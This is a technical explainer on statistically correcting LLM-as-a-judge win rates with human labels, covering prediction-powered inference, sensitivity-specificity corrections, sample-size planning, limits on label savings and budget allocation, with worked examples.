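In the earlier example, a model judge gave chatbot A a win rate of 62% over 1,000 prompts. On a random 200 of them, A's win rate was 63% according to the model and 57% according to people. Suppose the verdicts on those 200 prompts were as follows:

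| | Model prefers A | Model prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers A | 100 | 14 | 114 |
| Person prefers B | 26 | 60 | 86 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The usual corrections all have the form

corrected win rate = H + λ(M − m),

where H is the human win rate on the sample, m is the model's win rate on the same sample, and M is the model's win rate on all the prompts. Here M − m is −1 point, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly kinder to A than the full set. The correction therefore lowers the human figure of 57%, and the weight λ determines by how much.

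Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, originally set λ to 1. That gives 56%, the same as subtracting the model's six-point error from 62%. A later version uses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error. In this example, people preferred A on 79% of the prompts where the model preferred A and on 19% of the others, and the best λ is the difference between those two rates, 0.60.

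| Method | λ | A's win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample only | 0 | 57.0% | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, original | 1 | 56.0% | 6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.60 | 56.4% | 5.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.74 | 55.3% | 9.0 points |

With the tuned λ, the 200 human judgments and 1,000 model verdicts together give an estimate as precise as 277 human judgments would alone, so the model verdicts add the equivalent of 77 human judgments. Unlimited model verdicts would raise the total only to about 307.

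The gain is modest because the model explains only 35% of the variance in human verdicts in this example, despite agreeing with them 80% of the time. This share is R², the square of the correlation between human and model verdicts, and it is a more useful measure here than the agreement rate.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula that Jain and colleagues applied to approval rates. Sensitivity is how often the model picks A when people do, here 100 / 114, or 0.877. Specificity is how often it picks B when people do, here 60 / 86, or 0.698. A's corrected win rate is

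(0.62 + 0.698 − 1) / (0.877 + 0.698 − 1) = 55.3%.

Dividing by a number well below 1 magnifies chance differences between the sample and the full set. This makes the margin of error wider than with the human sample alone, so this evaluator would do better to ignore the model.

Lee and colleagues worked out the condition under which their correction is more precise than human judgments alone. With a large sample, the condition is equivalent to an R² of at least 0.5. If the win rate is 50% and errors are equally common in both directions, the judge has to agree with people at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

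The correction still removed nearly all the bias from win rates for six Arena chatbots. Its 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

This method is most useful when the human labels come from an older set of comparisons with a different win rate. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and A won 70% of the old comparisons but wins 50% of the new ones. The judge picks A in 72% of the old comparisons and 60% of the new ones. Subtracting the two-point error from the old set gives 58% for the new one, while the sensitivity-specificity formula gives the correct 50%.

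Reusing earlier estimates of a model judge's sensitivity and specificity works only if both stay the same on the new comparisons, and they may not. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people more often when one chatbot was much stronger than the other, so error rates measured on lopsided pairs would be too low for close ones. A fresh random sample of the new comparisons avoids this problem, and the tuned prediction-powered method is then more precise than a correction based on sensitivity and specificity.

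The prediction-powered method also handles ties more easily, because it can score each one as half a win. With ties, the sensitivity-specificity method has to estimate six error rates instead of two, one for each way of confusing A, B and a tie.

### When the judge treats systems differently

Both corrections can fail if the evaluator measures a judge's errors on one system and applies them to another. Suppose A and C each truly win 50% of their comparisons with the same baseline chatbot. On A's comparisons, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so the measured win rate is 60%. On C's, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, so the measured win rate is 50%.

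If people check only A's comparisons, subtracting the ten-point error from C's result gives 40%. Applying A's sensitivity and specificity to C gives 33%. Either way, C appears worse than A, although they are equally good.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that such differences can even reverse a ranking. They used GPT-4's answers to a multiple-choice test, 84% of which were correct, as the answer key. They then compared Claude Sonnet with hypothetical versions of it with some of its mistakes corrected. The improved versions ranked lower because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever GPT-4 had made a mistake.

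The remedy is to collect a separate human sample for each system, so the number of human judgments grows with the number of systems. A direct comparison of A and B needs only one sample, because a random sample of those comparisons already reflects any favoritism toward either system.

### A formula for the sample size

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the correction into a way of planning a study. The method is a doubly robust estimator, which works as follows:

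1. The model rates every item, and people rate a random sample. The evaluator sets each item's chance of being in the sample.
2. The evaluator uses the sample to predict human ratings from the model's ratings, then averages the predictions over all items.
3. For each item that people rated, the evaluator takes the human rating minus the prediction and divides it by the item's chance of selection. An item with a 10% chance therefore stands for ten items.
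4. The evaluator adds up these corrections, divides by the total number of items, and adds the result to the average prediction.

"Doubly robust" means the estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The evaluator sets the selection chances, so bad predictions widen the margin of error but don't bias the result in a large sample. If every item has the same chance of selection and the predictions follow a straight line, the method is essentially the tuned correction above.

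Let n* be the number of human ratings the study would need without a model, and N the number of items the model rates. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of human ratings needed with the model:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

If n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.70, then n is 2,000 × 0.30 / (10 − 0.70), or 65 after rounding up. As N grows, n falls toward n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, so adding more model ratings would save at most five human ones.

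The table shows what it takes to match 200 human ratings. The first column converts R² into agreement on a choice between A and B, assuming a 50% win rate and equally common errors in both directions.

| Agreement with people | R² | Human ratings, 400 model ratings | Human ratings, 2,000 model ratings | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.13 | 187 | 177 | 174 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 157 | 133 | 128 |
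| 85% | 0.50 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 92% | 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 97% | 0.90 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Kim's example with an R² of 0.70 therefore corresponds to 92% agreement, far more than most studies of chatbot comparisons report. GPT-5.5 reached 68% agreement with experts on the AI-written research reports, and at that level even unlimited model ratings would save only about 13% of the human work.

Two hundred human judgments are too few to tell similar chatbots apart. An evaluator needs about 780 for an 80% chance of detecting that one chatbot's true win rate against another is 55% rather than 50%. About 530 human judgments would be enough if the evaluator also had 5,000 verdicts from a model that agrees with people 80% of the time.

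The evaluator has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will be too small. If the evaluator plans for an R² of 0.70 and collects 65 human ratings, but the true value is 0.50, the result is only as precise as one from 126 human ratings alone. Kim recommends planning with a cautious value.

Disagreement among people also limits the savings. Suppose each person's vote matches the majority view 80% of the time. A model that always predicts the majority view would still match individual votes only 80% of the time, so its R² would be about 0.36. Kim's method treats human ratings as the standard and doesn't address unreliable raters.

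### Sampling more where the model predicts poorly

An evaluation needs somewhat fewer human ratings if people judge a larger share of the kinds of items the model predicts poorly. If ratings vary equally within each group of items, the best sampling rate for a group is proportional to √(1 − R²). In one of Kim's examples, two groups have 500 items each, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, people need to rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second. That total of 94 is about 8% lower than the roughly 102 needed when both groups are sampled at the same rate.

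A poor division can add far more ratings than a good one saves. Rating 150 items from the first group and 45 from the second takes 195 ratings to reach the same precision. In Kim's calculations, the best division saved up to 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when R² was 0.6 and 0.3. This design, unlike a review of disputed items alone, gives every item a known chance of selection, so the evaluator can weight the ratings to keep the result unbiased.

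Giving the model's verdicts a different weight in each group can help more. Suppose a judge agrees with people 80% of the time on coding prompts and 50% of the time on creative writing, with equal numbers of each and a 50% win rate in both. Overall agreement is 65%, so R² is 0.09 and the evaluator can save at most 9% of the human judgments. If the evaluator uses the model only for the coding prompts, where R² is 0.36, the maximum saving doubles to 18%.

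Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, develop a general version of this idea that learns from the labeled data which predictions to keep. In their simulations, the tuned correction sometimes did worse than human labels alone when λ had to be estimated from the labels, though it should never do worse if the evaluator knows the best λ.

### Why a model judge rarely halves the work

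Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much a model judge can save when every verdict is either right or wrong. They define the saving as the factor by which the model multiplies the value of the human labels. For any unbiased method that uses only the verdicts, and not the content of the prompts, this factor is at most

1 / (1 − R²).

They also proved that R² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the correct labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated system's own score. Such a judge therefore can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

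A judge saves fewer labels when the system is strong, because the system makes few mistakes and a judge that is no better makes at least as many. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers and the system answers half the questions correctly, R² is 0.64 and the judge can save up to 64% of the labels. If the system answers 90% correctly, R² falls to 0.39, because half of the answers the judge marks wrong are right.

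High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a model judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If A wins 90% of comparisons, a judge that picks A at random 90% of the time agrees with people 82% of the time and produces the right win rate. Its R² is zero, so it can't replace any human labels.

In tests, the factor stayed below two for all six chatbots when GPT-4 judged MT-Bench comparisons. On the knowledge test MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings, but the factor remained below two for systems as good as the judge or slightly weaker than it. These judges are now old, but the proof also applies to newer ones.

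Kim's example reduces the number of human ratings from 200 to between 60 and 65, more than a factor of three. This doesn't contradict the limit, because Kim assumed the judge's R² of 0.70 rather than measuring it. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge that makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system it evaluates can save up to a factor of 2 / ε. Going from 200 ratings to 60 would therefore require a judge that makes at most 60% as many mistakes as the system. That is plausible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a strong model judges a weak one.

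In a comparison between two similar chatbots, the win rate is near 50% and the judge's agreement with people is usually higher, so the factor-of-two proof doesn't apply. The limit of 1 / (1 − R²) still applies, and under it, saving more than half of the human judgments requires agreement above 85%, which is similarly hard for current judges to reach.

### Rankings with honest uncertainty

With several systems, the evaluator can report a range of possible ranks for each. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) use the tuned correction to estimate every system's win rate and the joint uncertainty in those estimates. They count one system as better than another only if the difference between their win rates is too large for this uncertainty to explain. If A and B are both clearly better than C but too close to separate, A and B each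 get the range 1–2 and C gets rank 3.

They tested the method on 12 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, using 6,336 comparisons in each run. GPT-4 judged all of them, and the method used human votes on only 990, or 15 for each pair of chatbots. The most likely rank differed from the one based on all 6,336 human votes for three of the 12 chatbots. With GPT-4's verdicts alone, it differed for seven, including the top two, even though the ranges were narrower. A ranking from model verdicts alone can therefore look more certain than one that also uses human votes, yet be less accurate.

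Combining human votes with those of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave a better balance between narrow ranges and accuracy than the 990 human votes alone, but adding votes from GPT-3.5, a weaker judge, did not. The method assumes that people vote honestly and that both sets of comparisons come from the same source. Its guarantee holds only for large samples.

### Dividing the budget

Once the evaluator knows the prices, the best mix of human and model judgments follows from a square-root rule derived in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). For the tuned correction, the number of model judgments per human judgment should be

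√( R² / (1 − R²) × human price / model price ).

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives example prices of $5 for a human judgment and $0.01 for a model judgment. At these prices, with an R² of 0.36, the best ratio is about 17 model judgments to each human judgment. At that ratio, $1,000 buys about 193 human judgments and 3,200 model judgments, which together are as precise as 292 human judgments. The same $1,000 would buy 200 human judgments if it were all spent on them.

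Because model judgments are cheap, evaluators can easily collect too many model judgments and too few human labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* describes a study with 1,000 prompts but only 50 high-quality labels, in which the shortage of labels caused about 90% of the uncertainty.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a similar limit for search results. People labeled the results of 30 searches, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged 60,000. Adding the model judgments reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as having people label 18 more searches would have. The model judgments cost $946, but 3,000 of them would have worked almost as well for about a twentieth of the price.

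An evaluation can combine several model judges with human raters. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) calculate how many items each judge should rate for a given budget. In one possible plan, a cheap model rates every item, a better model rates a sample to correct the cheap one, and people rate a smaller sample to correct the better one. In their experiments, the best plan relied mostly on cheap judges when the budget was small and added expensive ones as it grew. The evaluator has to know how closely the judges' ratings are related, which requires a pilot study or earlier data.

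Shared errors limit what a second judge can add, too. Suppose two judges each have an R² of 0.36. Using both raises R² to 0.53 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.40 if their verdicts have a correlation of 0.8.

Other methods allocate a budget for model judging without involving people. Saha and colleagues query a single judge more often on the items where its scores vary most, and reach the same worst-case error with almost half as many queries. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows for several judges and finds that each item needs only one, the judge with the lowest product of price and score variance. Both methods assume that a judge's scores are right on average, so they reduce random error but can't detect consistent bias. When Lee, Kim and colleagues tested their method on real ratings, the error leveled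 off above zero, possibly because of such bias.

### No reliable verdict on a single item

A corrected win rate can be accurate even if many of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong. In the 1,000-prompt example, the model disagreed with people on 20% of the sample, so it would probably disagree with them on about 160 of the 800 prompts that no person judged. The correction doesn't change any of the model's verdicts or identify the wrong ones. An evaluator who needs the right answer on each item still has to use a vote, a tiebreak or adjudication.

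The same limit applies to small groups of items. If the 200 human judgments are spread evenly over ten kinds of prompt, each kind gets 20, and the margin of error from those 20 alone is about 22 points. To measure each kind as precisely as the full set, the evaluator would need about 2,000 human judgments, or about 1,300 with unlimited verdicts from a model that agrees with people 80% of the time on every kind.
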